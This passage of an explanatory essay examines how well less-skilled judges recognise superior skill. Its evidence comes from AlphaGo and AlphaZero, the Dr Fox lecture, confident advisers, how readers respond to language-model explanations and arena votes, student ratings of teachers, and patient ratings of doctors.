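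Suppose the player reaches 2,000 with the weaker engine alone and 2,300 with the stronger one. A rating near 2,300 with both engines would mean that the player can usually tell whose advice is better. A player who can't tell would do worse. If every move contributes a little to the result, choosing between the engines at random should give a rating of about 2,150. If most games are decided by one or two serious mistakes, following the weaker engine at the wrong moment is enough to lose, and the rating will stay close to 2,000.

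The experimenter could repeat this with stronger and stronger pairs to look for the level beyond which the player is only guessing. A player might easily tell an engine rated 1,800 from one rated 2,100 but be unable to tell 2,700 from 3,300, although the second gap is twice as wide. The experiment could also show whether players favor the weaker engine because its moves look more like their own. The model of grading by comparison predicts that they will if they share the weaker engine's mistakes.

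The player's chances would depend heavily on what the player could see of the engines' analysis. A single recommended move is weak evidence. If a game's result reflects 30 equally important moves, a difference in skill shows up in one move only about a fifth as clearly as in the whole game. Seeing each engine's predicted line of play would help, because the player could follow it and look for a flaw. A player with enough time could make the engines play each other, which requires no judgment of chess.

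Very strong players draw more often, so two engines may be hard to separate because their results really are similar. Another difficulty is that weak engines make mistakes humans wouldn't, which could make them easier to spot than a weak human adviser.

### Forecasts about AlphaGo

In October 2015, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Professional players studied those games before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. The University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reports that the professionals gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10 percent chance of winning each game. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

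If AlphaGo's true chance of winning had been 10 percent in each game, independently, it would have won at least four out of five about once in 2,200 matches. A 10 percent chance corresponds to an Elo rating about 380 points below Lee's, while winning 80 percent of games corresponds to one about 240 points above his. Five games are too few to estimate AlphaGo's rating precisely, but the forecast was clearly far too low.

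Others made the same mistake. *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?* (2016), a poll on a Go forum, shows 80 of 113 votes for Lee and 23 for AlphaGo. Lee's share was probably even higher before the match, because some people seem to have voted after the result. A forum member congratulated the seven people who had predicted the exact score, but the poll now shows twelve votes for it. In *8 years later* (2024), Lee recalls expecting an easy victory.

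The experts hadn't seen the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee, so this isn't a clear case of experts failing to recognise superior skill. AlphaGo kept training for five months after it played Fan Hui. Andy Okun, reporting from a Go conference in China in 2017, wrote that David Silver, the project's lead researcher, said the version that beat Lee could give the earlier one a three-stone handicap. This means the earlier version would start with three extra stones on the board.

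A gain of three stones in five months is a huge improvement at this level. According to a member of the Go forum, professionals had suggested that they would need a handicap of about three stones against a perfect player. If three stones meant the same for AlphaGo as for humans, the program had improved by roughly the gap that professionals saw between themselves and perfect play. In that case, the professionals' estimate for the version they had studied could have been about right.

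Silver warned that these handicaps may not convert directly into human ones. Okun explains that AlphaGo tends to play slowly when it is ahead. A version given three extra stones may therefore give its opponent many chances to catch up, which would exaggerate the difference between the two. The gain was probably large, but nobody can say exactly how much of the forecasting error it explains, because the October version never played Lee.

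The professionals also thought they were judging a player weaker than Lee. Their mistake therefore suggests that they didn't allow enough for improvement they couldn't see. It is poor evidence that people can't recognise skill above their own. One forum member expected Lee to win 5–0 or 4–1 but was very uncertain, because nobody outside the company knew how much AlphaGo had improved. That was more reasonable than a flat 5 or 10 percent. Even the developers, who had encouraging internal tests, didn't know how the program would compare with a player of Lee's strength.

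### Strange moves and narrow wins

The match provides more direct evidence about judging superior play. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game went against conventional ideas about Go, and Fan Hui called it strange but beautiful. The University of Toronto also quotes Chris Maddison, an AlphaGo researcher, who thought the move could challenge long-held beliefs about the game.

AlphaGo's Move 37 shows how people can go wrong when they judge a move against what they would play themselves. A professional who would never play a move usually has good reason to think it bad, because most moves that no professional would play are bad. AlphaGo's wins gave people reason to reconsider, since after several of them it was more likely that the move was good and the conventional wisdom incomplete. But winning the game doesn't prove that the move was the best one, because a strong player can make a mistake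 and still win. Maddison notes that it is generally hard to say which moves in a Go game are decisive.

Lee's 78th move in the fourth game against AlphaGo seems to have been the turning point in the only game he won, and professionals named it "God's Touch". AlphaGo had estimated the chance that anyone would play it at one in ten thousand. So a player who is stronger overall can still consider a very good move extremely unlikely.

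Weaker players may see nothing special in such play. When DeepMind published games that AlphaGo had played against itself, one forum member called them remarkable. Another replied that he had seen plenty of players at 8 kyu, a middling amateur level, play like that, but added that he wasn't "anywhere near strong enough to really appreciate it". The first then pointed out that the odd moves worked, as the published commentaries showed. This is only one exchange, but it shows that a move far above the judge's level can look to him like a much weaker player's, and that he can know this and discount his own impression.

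The margin of victory is another misleading cue. In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. AlphaGo chose its moves with the help of a network that estimated the chance of winning, not the size of the win. It would therefore choose a move with a 99 percent chance of winning by half a point over one with a 95 percent chance of winning by twenty. A spectator who judges strength by the margin will think such a player barely won.

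An extreme case came in May 2017, when a later version of AlphaGo beat the leading Chinese professional Ke Jie by half a point in their opening game. By Silver's measurements, this version was three stones stronger than the one that had beaten Lee. It had also gone undefeated in 60 games against top professionals. A player with a 95 percent chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row less than one time in 20. This streak was therefore strong evidence of a large gap in strength, which the half-point margin against Ke Jie concealed.

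### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People's ability to judge stronger play can improve. Lee writes that Go students can now learn far more by studying games that AI has played. But a student who copies an AI's opening moves may not understand them, so better results alone don't show that the student has become a better judge.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tested whether strong chess players could learn new ideas from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They searched the program's internal representations of chess positions for concepts, meaning patterns that influence its play. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI system and that seemed to be missing from human games.

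They then worked with four of the world's top grandmasters, who studied positions that illustrated the concepts. All four did better afterwards than they had at the start. These players already knew about as much chess as any human, so the result suggests that the best humans can learn at least some of the superhuman play that is unfamiliar to them. A grandmaster who has learned one of these concepts should be less likely to mistake it for a blunder when an opponent uses it.

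The study had only four players, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It compared them with their own earlier performance, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with that kind of position. Schut and colleagues also looked only for concepts with a simple mathematical form, and gave the grandmasters a fixed amount of time to learn them. More time might have helped, but some of what AlphaZero does may be too complicated to put into a form a human can learn. The researchers had already left out concepts that another AI system couldn't learn, so they were testing the ones that were easiest to teach.

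## Confidence, fluency and presentation as signs of competence

People who can't follow what an expert says can still notice a confident tone, a smooth delivery or a neat layout. Researchers test how much these cues sway people by varying the presentation while keeping the content the same, or at least measuring it.

### The Dr Fox lecture

In 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly had an actor lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". According to the statistics magazine Significance, the audience believed he was Dr Myron L. Fox, a pupil of the mathematician John von Neumann. The actor knew nothing about the subject and had based the talk on a *Scientific American* article. Armstrong (1980) describes an hour of double talk, contradictions, false logic and irrelevant jokes, followed by half an hour of discussion. The talk was given to three audiences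 totalling 55 people, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. They rated it clear and stimulating, and none realised that it was nonsense.

The experiment had no comparison group. Nobody heard a real expert on the subject, or the same nonsense from a dull speaker, so the ratings can't show how much the delivery contributed. Either the actor's fake credentials or his distinguished appearance could also have impressed people by itself. Listeners who believed they were hearing an authority on an unfamiliar subject had some reason to blame themselves when they couldn't follow him.

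According to Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, the researchers hypothesised that an impressive lecture could leave experienced students satisfied that they had learned something even if the content was meaningless. Finding a lecture clear and stimulating is not quite the same as believing one has learned from it. *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014) describes a replication with the original video in which several samples of students again rated the lecture well but, when asked directly, didn't think they had learned anything. They had enjoyed the lecture without being misled about their learning, though they may not have recognised the speaker as a fraud.

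A follow-up study of 207 students varied both the delivery and the amount of content, according to an abstract reprinted in the magazine Discover. Students gave better ratings to lectures with more content when the delivery was dull, but the amount of content didn't affect their ratings when it was lively. Students who saw a lively lecture also did better on a 26-question test. Lively delivery therefore hid differences in content but made the teaching more effective, so high marks for the lecturer's teaching were partly justified.

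### Confident advisers

The psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone tested confidence separately from charm and credentials. Their paper *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004) reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident and gave more extreme probabilities. The students tended to prefer the overconfident one. They also thought he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been right more often. Price and Stone call this inference from confidence to knowledge the confidence heuristic.

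Suppose two advisers each predict whether 24 stocks will rise or fall, and each gets 17 right. (The experiments also used 24 stocks, according to Wake Forest University (2001).) One says he is 70 percent sure every time, and the other says 95 percent. The first adviser's clients know roughly how often he will be wrong, but the second adviser's clients will risk too much on each prediction.

Price and Stone asked students which of two advisers they would rather hire, and two thirds chose the overconfident one, according to Wake Forest University. Half would have chosen him if the students had no preference, so his extra confidence changed the choice of about one student in six.

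Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy (2012) found that highly confident people attained higher status in groups whether or not their ability justified their confidence. But *When overconfidence is revealed to others* points out that the other members of these groups were unlikely to discover how able the confident people were.

### When the judge can see the mistakes

Overconfidence can backfire if people find out about it. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) describes earlier work in which Tenney and colleagues gave people hypothetical eyewitness testimony. An error badly damaged the credibility of a confident witness but did much less harm to a witness who had sounded unsure.

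Sah and her co-authors wanted to know when people trust confidence and when they punish it. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to guess strangers' weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. Each participant got advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures and claimed to be either about 95 percent or about 30 percent sure. For the first five photographs, the adviser was either right every time or wrong every time by at least two ten-pound intervals. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs.

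Participants then rated the adviser's credibility from 1 to 5. Accurate advisers averaged 4.00 when confident and 3.67 when unsure. Inaccurate advisers averaged 2.23 when confident and 2.84 when unsure. Confidence did not clearly affect how far participants moved their own guesses towards the advice. They moved 84 percent of the way when the adviser was accurate and 54 percent when the adviser was inaccurate.

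In a second experiment, with 377 people, some participants never learned whether the adviser was right. They rated confident advisers 3.54 on average and unsure ones 3.20, a difference of about half a standard deviation, and the advisers' accuracy had no effect on these ratings. Confidence affected their guesses much more than their ratings. They moved their guesses 93 percent of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate, compared with 60 percent for an unsure adviser's.

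People can therefore hold confident mistakes against an adviser only if they can see the mistakes, and they may not check even when they can. A third group could find out how accurate the adviser was, but had to give up one lottery ticket for each photograph they asked about. Of those with an unsure adviser, 53 percent gave up at least one ticket, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident adviser. So confidence made the advice more persuasive and made people less likely to check it.

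Mistakes are also much easier to see in this experiment than in most expert work. Each answer can be checked with a bathroom scale, and the bad advisers were wrong five times in a row. An adviser who claims to be 95 percent sure but is right only 85 percent of the time would still answer all five questions correctly 44 percent of the time.

A judge who is less able than the target also has trouble telling a mistake from a disagreement. If the judge grades the target's answers by comparing them with their own, they will count some of a perfect target's answers as mistakes. If the target gave every answer confidently, it would seem to the judge to be often confident and wrong, and participants in these experiments trusted that kind of source least. This suggests that without an answer key, experience with a confident expert could make a judge trust the expert less because of correct answers.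 Sah and her co-authors didn't test this, because their participants learned the true weights.

### Fluent lecturers and long words

Psychologists call the ease with which people take in information "fluency". Carpenter, Wilford, Kornell and Mullaney (2013) found that students expected to remember more after watching a fluent lecturer than a halting one, but didn't remember more. These students were judging their own learning, not the lecturer's knowledge. But someone who wrongly thinks they understood a lecture is likely to overrate the lecturer's explanations too.

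Later experiments used longer lectures and got mixed results. Researchers often film the same instructor giving a lecture in different ways. For example, *The effect of instructor fluency on students’ perceptions of instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues) used a 22-minute lecture whose fluent version was "strong, confident, and deliberate". Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues reported the result in their title, *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. But *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) found that fluent delivery can also improve learning. Lively delivery had done the same for the 207 students in the Dr Fox follow-up. So students who expect to learn more from a fluent lecturer are sometimes right.

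Readers also seem to prefer fluency. In 2006 the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer found that they judged authors less intelligent when the text used needlessly long words. Dr Fox's jargon did not have this effect, perhaps because his credentials gave the audience another explanation for not understanding him.

### Longer explanations

Language models write fluently about almost anything, whether or not they are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how the length of a model's explanation affects readers. They used three now outdated models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o. Each model first answered a question and then wrote explanations of different lengths, so the length couldn't affect whether the answer was right. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones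 34. A third version, about nine words long, stated only the answer and how sure the model was.

The 179 people in this part of the study estimated the chance that each answer was correct. They were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they didn't. This ratio is strong evidence of a difference, but it doesn't measure how large it is.

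Long explanations didn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, a participant would have been more confident in the correct one about 54 percent of the time with long explanations and 57 percent with none. The difference could easily be chance, and both figures are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Readers also responded strongly to the model's wording. Their confidence in an answer was lowest when the model wrote "I am not sure", higher when it wrote "somewhat sure", and highest when it wrote "sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to accuracy, so the wording didn't indicate whether an answer was right. A model also assigns a probability to its answer, which readers don't normally see. In these models, that probability was a much better guide to accuracy than the readers' own impressions.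 When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the probability, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the models' ordinary explanations. It is therefore reasonable to trust a confident answer if the model sounds confident only when it is likely to be right. However, matching the wording to the probability didn't help participants choose the right answers themselves on the multiple-choice questions.

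### What users expect from a model

People usually hear something about a model before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first read a page presented as a description of their model. The page described the actual model for a third of them, a stronger model for another third and a weaker one for the rest. They then used their model for three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to apply for a job and inventing funny acronyms.

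People who had read about a stronger model rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before starting the tasks, compared with 4.79 among those who had read about a weaker one, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations. The difference for usefulness and ease of use was 0.43 standard deviations. After the three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed. The description had no clear effect on the quality of the finished work, which was better when the model actually was stronger.

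The title refers to a further result about how much people's impressions changed during the session. These changes had almost no correlation with the quality of people's work (−0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence), but correlated much more strongly with how well the model had met their expectations (0.47 and 0.50).

The evidence that users ignore performance is weaker than it sounds. People who had read about a top model started with higher ratings, which had more room to drop, so a link between their change of opinion and disappointed expectations isn't surprising. GPT-5 graded the finished work, and its grades correlated at only about 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. With grades this unreliable, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between quality and impressions. The evidence for the effect on first impressions is much stronger,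 because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

### Bold text and votes

Websites that rank models by popular vote hide the models' names so that reputation doesn't influence the votes. Compar:IA, which the French government runs, shows users two anonymous answers to their question and asks which they prefer. But the answers still differ in style, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that some voters may not read both carefully and may choose by length, tone or formatting.

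In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 127,000 of these votes, controlling for which model wrote each answer and for other features of its style. If two answers are otherwise equally likely to win, one with a standard deviation more bold text than its rival wins about 52.6 percent of the time. The figure is 52.0 percent for length and 53.9 percent for variety of vocabulary, measured as the share of different words in each stretch of 50.

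These advantages are small in a single vote, but they add up for a model that regularly uses bold text. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for all the features they measured, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, whose answers are heavily formatted, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, whose answers are more concise, rose 43.

The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the adjusted ranking is closer to the models' real ability. Zilinskas and colleagues compared both rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability that doesn't use these votes. Across the 38 models they could compare, the original ranking's correlation with the index was 0.72 and the fully adjusted ranking's was 0.64. The adjusted ranking also matched five of six more specialised benchmarks less closely, but these differences are very uncertain because each benchmark included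 so few of the models.

One explanation is that better models also write better-organised answers, so adjusting for style removes part of what makes them better. The results for length fit this explanation. Among shorter answers, an extra standard deviation of length raised the chance of winning from 50 to about 59 percent, but among longer answers only to about 51.5 percent. This difference suggests that voters wanted complete answers rather than simply long ones, since extra length would stop mattering once an answer was complete.

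Bold text also mattered much less to users who asked more than one question before voting. It raised the odds of winning by 3.1 percent among them, compared with 15.8 percent among users who voted after one question. The effect of vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps people who read more of a model's work rely less on formatting, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A better test would show users the same answer with and without bold text.

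### When a cue is worth following

A cue is useful if competent people show it more often than incompetent ones. Suppose half of all advisers are competent, and 80 percent of the competent ones sound confident but only 40 percent of the others do. A client who picks a confident adviser then has a 67 percent chance of getting a competent one, instead of 50 percent. Sah and colleagues note that in earlier studies, where advisers expressed their own confidence, confidence was often associated with accuracy, so people may have been right to follow it. The experiments with fictional advisers were designed to remove this connection, so they show that people rely on confidence but not that this usually misleads them.

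Confidence can be a poor sign of competence because people don't know how good they are. The weakest and strongest students in Kruger and Dunning's logic test gave almost the same estimates of their scores, so a judge could not have used those estimates to tell which students were better.

Confidence can also stop being a sign of competence because advisers can profit from sounding competent. Many professional advisers earn money when clients follow their advice, whether or not it is good. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) discuss research suggesting that some advisers knowingly overstate their confidence because they think it helps them, and that people are more likely to choose advisers who give more precise estimates. In the example above, if the incompetent advisers also learned to sound confident 80 percent of the time, the client's chance of finding a competent one would fall back to 50 percent.

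Something similar can happen to language models without anyone intending to mislead. Developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and *compar:IA* notes that the models can pick up biases in those preferences. If voters prefer bold text, training on their votes will lead models to use more of it, including in wrong answers. As developers train more on such votes, a model's style becomes a weaker sign of its ability.

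Even a cue that nobody has manipulated may not help a judge choose between two very able people. If 80 percent of good surgeons and 80 percent of outstanding ones sound confident, a patient who has ruled out incompetent surgeons can't use confidence to choose among the rest.

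## Student ratings of teachers compared with measured learning

Most universities ask students to rate their teachers, and many use the ratings to decide whom to hire or promote. The students usually know far less about the subject than the teacher does. But they have months to form an opinion, while the audience for the Dr Fox lecture had an hour and a half.

### Many sections of one course

Researchers test whether students learn more from the teachers they rate highly by comparing sections of large university courses. Each section has its own teacher, but all sections follow the same outline and take the same final exam, and students rate their teachers before taking it. If the ratings reflect learning, sections with higher average ratings should also have higher average exam scores.

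Researchers compare section averages because everyone in a section had the same teacher. If the students with the best marks in a section also gave the best ratings, that might only mean that successful students are happier.

The exam is a fair check on student ratings only if the sections began with equally able students. If able students sign up for popular teachers' sections, those sections will do better even if the teaching is no better. Randomly assigning students to sections prevents this, but few universities do it. Elsewhere, researchers can use earlier grades or test scores to adjust for differences in ability.

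### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

The US Air Force Academy assigns students to sections of required courses at random. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. For each required course, the registrar's algorithm spread women and then male athletes evenly across the sections before placing everyone else, and it assigned students at random within each group. Carrell and West ran two sets of 80 tests for uneven ability between sections. One set had one positive result and the other had three, while chance alone would produce about four in each set.

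Carrell and West concentrated on introductory calculus because its professors marked the exams together, each grading the same question for every student. Professors also set no quizzes of their own, so a lenient professor couldn't raise his students' grades. All students, including humanities majors, then had to take more courses that build on calculus, such as physics and engineering, so they could also measure how each calculus professor's students did later.

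Professors rated higher for helping students learn tended to have students who did better in calculus (rank correlation of 0.36) but worse in the later courses (−0.31). Ratings of how well the professor knew the material showed the same pattern. The professor who ranked last for students' results in the later courses ranked sixth for ratings.

Carrell and West suggest that some professors may have taught to the test, since all of them saw the exam in advance. Students who did badly in calculus may also have worked harder afterwards, which would make their professor's teaching look better than it was.

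The negative correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. In Carrell and West's rankings, professors' effects on calculus results and on later results correlated at −0.68, but the variances in their statistical model imply a correlation of only about −0.15, which could easily be zero. The rankings exaggerate the negative relationship because the model estimates that when a whole section does well for reasons unrelated to the professor, nearly all of that advantage carries over to later courses. If a section does very well in calculus but only about average afterwards, the model therefore assigns the professor a positive effect on calculus results and a negative effect on later ones. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the rankings would correlate at about −0.5 even if the two effects were unrelated.

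Anything associated with good calculus results, including high ratings, will then tend to look harmful to results in later courses. The study is good evidence that ratings failed to identify the professors whose students did best in later courses, but not that students give those professors lower ratings. In an earlier version, which also covered other subjects, Carrell and West call ratings only "poor predictors" of later results.

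### Demanding teachers at Bocconi

Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a clearer conflict between ratings and learning at Bocconi University in Milan. They followed 1,206 students who entered in 1998, whom the university randomly assigned to a class for each compulsory course. All classes in a course had the same syllabus and, within each degree programme, the same exam. Braga and colleagues estimated each teacher's effect from the students' grades in other compulsory courses taken in the same term or later, controlling for factors such as class size, the mix of students, and the teacher's age and rank.

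Students rated the overall quality of teachers who were one standard deviation more effective about half a standard deviation lower. That would move a teacher from the middle of the ratings to the 31st percentile. Teachers whose students did well in the teacher's own exam got better ratings. The version Braga and colleagues published in 2014 also reports a negative correlation between ratings and effectiveness.

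They explain the result with a simple model in which a student's satisfaction is

grade − effort² / (2 × ability).

Suppose one teacher drills students on old exam questions, so that everyone gets a grade of 20 with no effort, while another teaches the subject properly. An able student gets 28 from the second teacher, but the effort feels like losing 5 points. That leaves a satisfaction of 23, which is higher than the 20 from the first teacher. A weaker student gets 24 from the second teacher, but the effort feels like losing 8 points. That leaves a satisfaction of 16, so this student is less satisfied than with the first teacher despite getting a better grade.

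The students in this model know exactly what kind of teacher they have, but good teachers can still get bad ratings if the students are rating how pleasant the course was.

Two further findings fit the model. In classes with an unusually large share of students who had done well on the entrance test, the negative link between ratings and effectiveness was only about a quarter as strong. Able students may find hard work less unpleasant, as the model assumes, but they may also be better judges of teaching. Ratings were also lower on cold and rainy days, although the questions were about the whole course and students answered them before that day's lecture. This suggests that mood affects ratings. Ratings were higher on foggy days, which is harder to explain.

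### Why an earlier review found a higher correlation

For decades, defenders of student ratings relied on a 1981 review in which Peter Cohen combined 68 studies of courses taught in multiple sections and found an average correlation of 0.43 between ratings and learning. At that correlation, the better-rated of two sections would also have the higher exam average about 64 percent of the time.

Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, argue that small studies inflated this figure. Some covered only five sections. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, while with 30 sections 0.36 is enough. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies that get published will mostly be ones that found very high correlations by luck. Several small studies in Cohen's review reported correlations above 0.9,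 and Cohen gave them as much weight as studies many times larger. When Uttl and colleagues included only the studies from Cohen's review with at least 30 sections, the correlation fell to 0.27.

Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies, in which the average correlation between student ratings and measured learning was 0.23. The average was 0.30 in studies that did not adjust for students' earlier ability and 0.12 in those that did. Different corrections for small-study bias lowered the 0.12 to between −0.06 and 0.08. Uttl and colleagues conclude that ratings and learning are unrelated.

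There is strong evidence that the estimate of 0.43 was much too high, but weaker evidence that the true correlation is zero. Three of the four largest studies that allowed for students' ability are by Bruce Weinberg and Masanori Hashimoto, and all three are about economics courses. A correlation of around 0.1 would still fit the evidence, but it would be of little use to a dean, because the better-rated of two sections would have the higher exam average only about 53 percent of the time.

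Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto (2007) measured learning by students' grades in later courses. Ratings of teachers rose with students' current grades, but when the researchers controlled for those grades, they found no relation between ratings and learning. They attribute this partly to students not knowing how much they have learned.

### Learning more but feeling that one has learned less

Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested Harvard students' sense of their own learning in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*. They randomly divided 149 physics students between two rooms for two classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. Each student heard a polished lecture in one class, in which the instructor solved a series of problems. In the other class, the student tried the same kind of problems in a small group before the instructor showed the solution.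 The slides, handouts and solutions were the same for both methods.

After each class, students said how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test. The person who wrote the tests hadn't seen the teaching materials, and the instructors hadn't seen the tests. Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after the active class than after the lecture, but felt they had learned less, by 0.56 standard deviations. They also rated the lecturer's teaching more highly and would have preferred all their physics classes to be lectures.

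Students may take effort as a sign of bad teaching because a good lecture keeps them from noticing what they don't understand. They can follow each step as an expert solves a problem and easily believe they could have solved it themselves, but they find out that they can't when they have to try it first. Of 17 students the researchers interviewed, 14 described frustration or confusion in the active classes, and 15 found them disjointed compared with the lecture. Ten worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. As in the experiments on fluent lecturers, students seem to have assumed that the class that felt easier was more useful.

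Deslauriers and colleagues also found that the feeling of learning matched test scores better among students who knew more physics at the start. Kruger and Dunning would predict this, but the statistical evidence for it was modest. Students could also learn to interpret the feeling differently. In another course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining that hard work can feel like poor learning. By the end of the semester, more than 65 percent of students said their opinion of active teaching had improved. The course had no comparison group, however, and some students would probably have changed their minds anyway.

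Other studies show that the mismatch is common but not universal. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports that 67.5 percent of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 percent in courses with little. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, a small randomised study by Allen and Baughman (2016), active workshops were associated with more knowledge but not with better evaluations. But the randomised trial in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* found that medical students felt they learned more in the active class. They may have been better at judging their own learning because they already had degrees and a year of medical school. The material was also different, and the result didn't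 depend on students' earlier academic performance.

### What students can report

Even if ratings are a poor measure of learning, students see things that nobody else at the university does, such as whether the teacher turns up on time, answers questions, can be heard at the back and treats people with respect. A student who is failing calculus can report these things as reliably as one who is top of the class. Uttl and colleagues want universities to stop using ratings to measure teaching effectiveness, but they don't object to teachers using them as feedback.

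Clarity is harder for students to judge. They can say whether an explanation was clear to them, which a teacher needs to know, but a lecturer can make a difficult idea seem clear by leaving out the difficult part. At Bocconi, the more effective teachers also got lower ratings for clarity.

Exam scores are also an imperfect measure of teaching. An exam may test little more than recall, and its results may not reflect a teacher's success in getting students interested enough to read about the subject for years.

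Chance also has a large effect on a section's average score. At the Air Force Academy, a professor one standard deviation better than average raised calculus scores by only about 5 percent of a standard deviation. Even after Carrell and West allowed for students' ability, differences between professors made up only about 4 percent of the variance in the average scores of 20-student sections. Perfectly accurate ratings would therefore have correlated at only about 0.2 with those averages. The limit is higher where teachers differ more or sections are larger. Still, a correlation of 0.1 in a multi-section study doesn't prove that students can't judge teaching, because it may be low partly because one exam is a poor measure of one teacher's effect.

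### Ignorance, leniency and bias

Ratings can be wrong for reasons unrelated to how much students know. A student may rate a teacher highly for generous marking while knowing that the marks are generous. This can't explain the calculus results at the Air Force Academy, where teachers marked jointly, but Bocconi's teachers usually marked their own classes. Teachers of Bocconi's main statistics course normally exchanged papers at random, and Braga and colleagues recall that average grades rose substantially in the one year they didn't. Bocconi students rated teachers before the exam, so lenient marking could affect ratings only if students expected it.

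Prejudice is another cause of the mismatch between ratings and learning. Uttl and colleagues list the teacher's sex, accent and looks among the factors that may influence ratings, along with whether the course was compulsory. Knowing more about the subject wouldn't remove a student's prejudice against an accent.

Students also lack a comparison. To say how good a calculus teacher is, a student, even one who already knows calculus, has to guess how much he would have learned from someone else. But a comparison isn't always enough. By the second class of the Harvard experiment, the students had tried both methods, and those in the lecture still rated their learning higher than those in the active class rated theirs.

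There is therefore fairly little direct evidence that ignorance of the subject makes ratings worse. It consists mainly of the modest effect of prior knowledge at Harvard and the results from Bocconi's more able classes, which have another possible explanation. Braga and colleagues suggest asking students for their opinions later, after they have had a chance to use what they learned. A student who easily passes the second calculus course has some evidence about the first teacher that he didn't have at the time, although he may have forgotten much of what that teacher did.

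## Patient and public ratings of doctors compared with clinical quality

Patients know whether a doctor listened to them, how long they sat in the waiting room and how much the treatment hurt. In *Can patients be satisfied to death*, Hays (2015) calls patients the best source of information on communication, courtesy and access to care.

Patients find it harder to see technical quality, which covers whether the diagnosis was right, whether the treatment suited it and how well the doctor carried out the treatment. When a doctor forgets to order a recommended test, the patient sees no sign of the omission. Patients can notice a complication such as an infected wound, but they can't tell whether a better surgeon would have prevented it.

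### Ratings and medical records

The physician John Chang and colleagues compared ratings by 236 patients aged 65 or older with the care those patients had received over 13 months. The researchers checked medical records against 207 standards for 22 conditions, such as pneumonia and heart disease (RAND, 2006). The patients rated their care 9 out of 10 on average but had received only 55 percent of the care the standards recommend.

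Those two figures don't show that patients judge badly, because a rating of 9 doesn't mean "90 percent of recommended care". A better test is whether patients who got better care gave higher ratings. *Patients' global ratings of their health care* (2006) reports no significant link between quality of care and ratings, but patients whose doctors communicated better did give higher ratings.

The study could have missed a weak association, particularly since most ratings were probably close to the top of the scale. Fiscella and colleagues (2007) mention this problem and also note that patients tend to give a doctor similar marks for everything. A patient who likes the doctor's manner may therefore also give high marks for skill.

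Medical records are also an imperfect standard for judging clinical quality. Hays cites a study in which patients who received more of the recommended care did not have significantly better physical health afterward.

People who work in a clinic seem to judge its technical quality better than its patients do. *Comparison of Perceived and Technical Healthcare Quality in Primary Health Facilities* found that technical quality in Ghanaian clinics had a correlation of 0.46 with staff ratings and −0.10 with patients' ratings. The difference isn't necessarily due to staff's medical training, since they also see what happens when no patient is in the room.

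### Online reviews

Timothy Daskivich and colleagues looked up 78 specialists on five rating websites and compared their ratings with the performance scores their hospital gave them. Those scores included reviews by colleagues, readmissions, length of stay and adherence to guidelines (ClearHealthCosts, 2017). HealthExec's *Online ratings do not correlate to physician performance* reports no significant correlation between the ratings and the scores. Depending on the website, only 5 to 32 percent of the doctors with low performance scores also had low ratings from patients. If "low" means the bottom quarter on both measures, we would expect 25 percent by chance.

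With 78 doctors, a correlation has to reach about 0.22 to be statistically significant, so a weaker one could exist without being detected. A doctor's ratings tended to be similar across websites, so patients were responding to something real. Brennan Spiegel, one of the researchers, suggests it was the doctor's manner or the service at the front desk.

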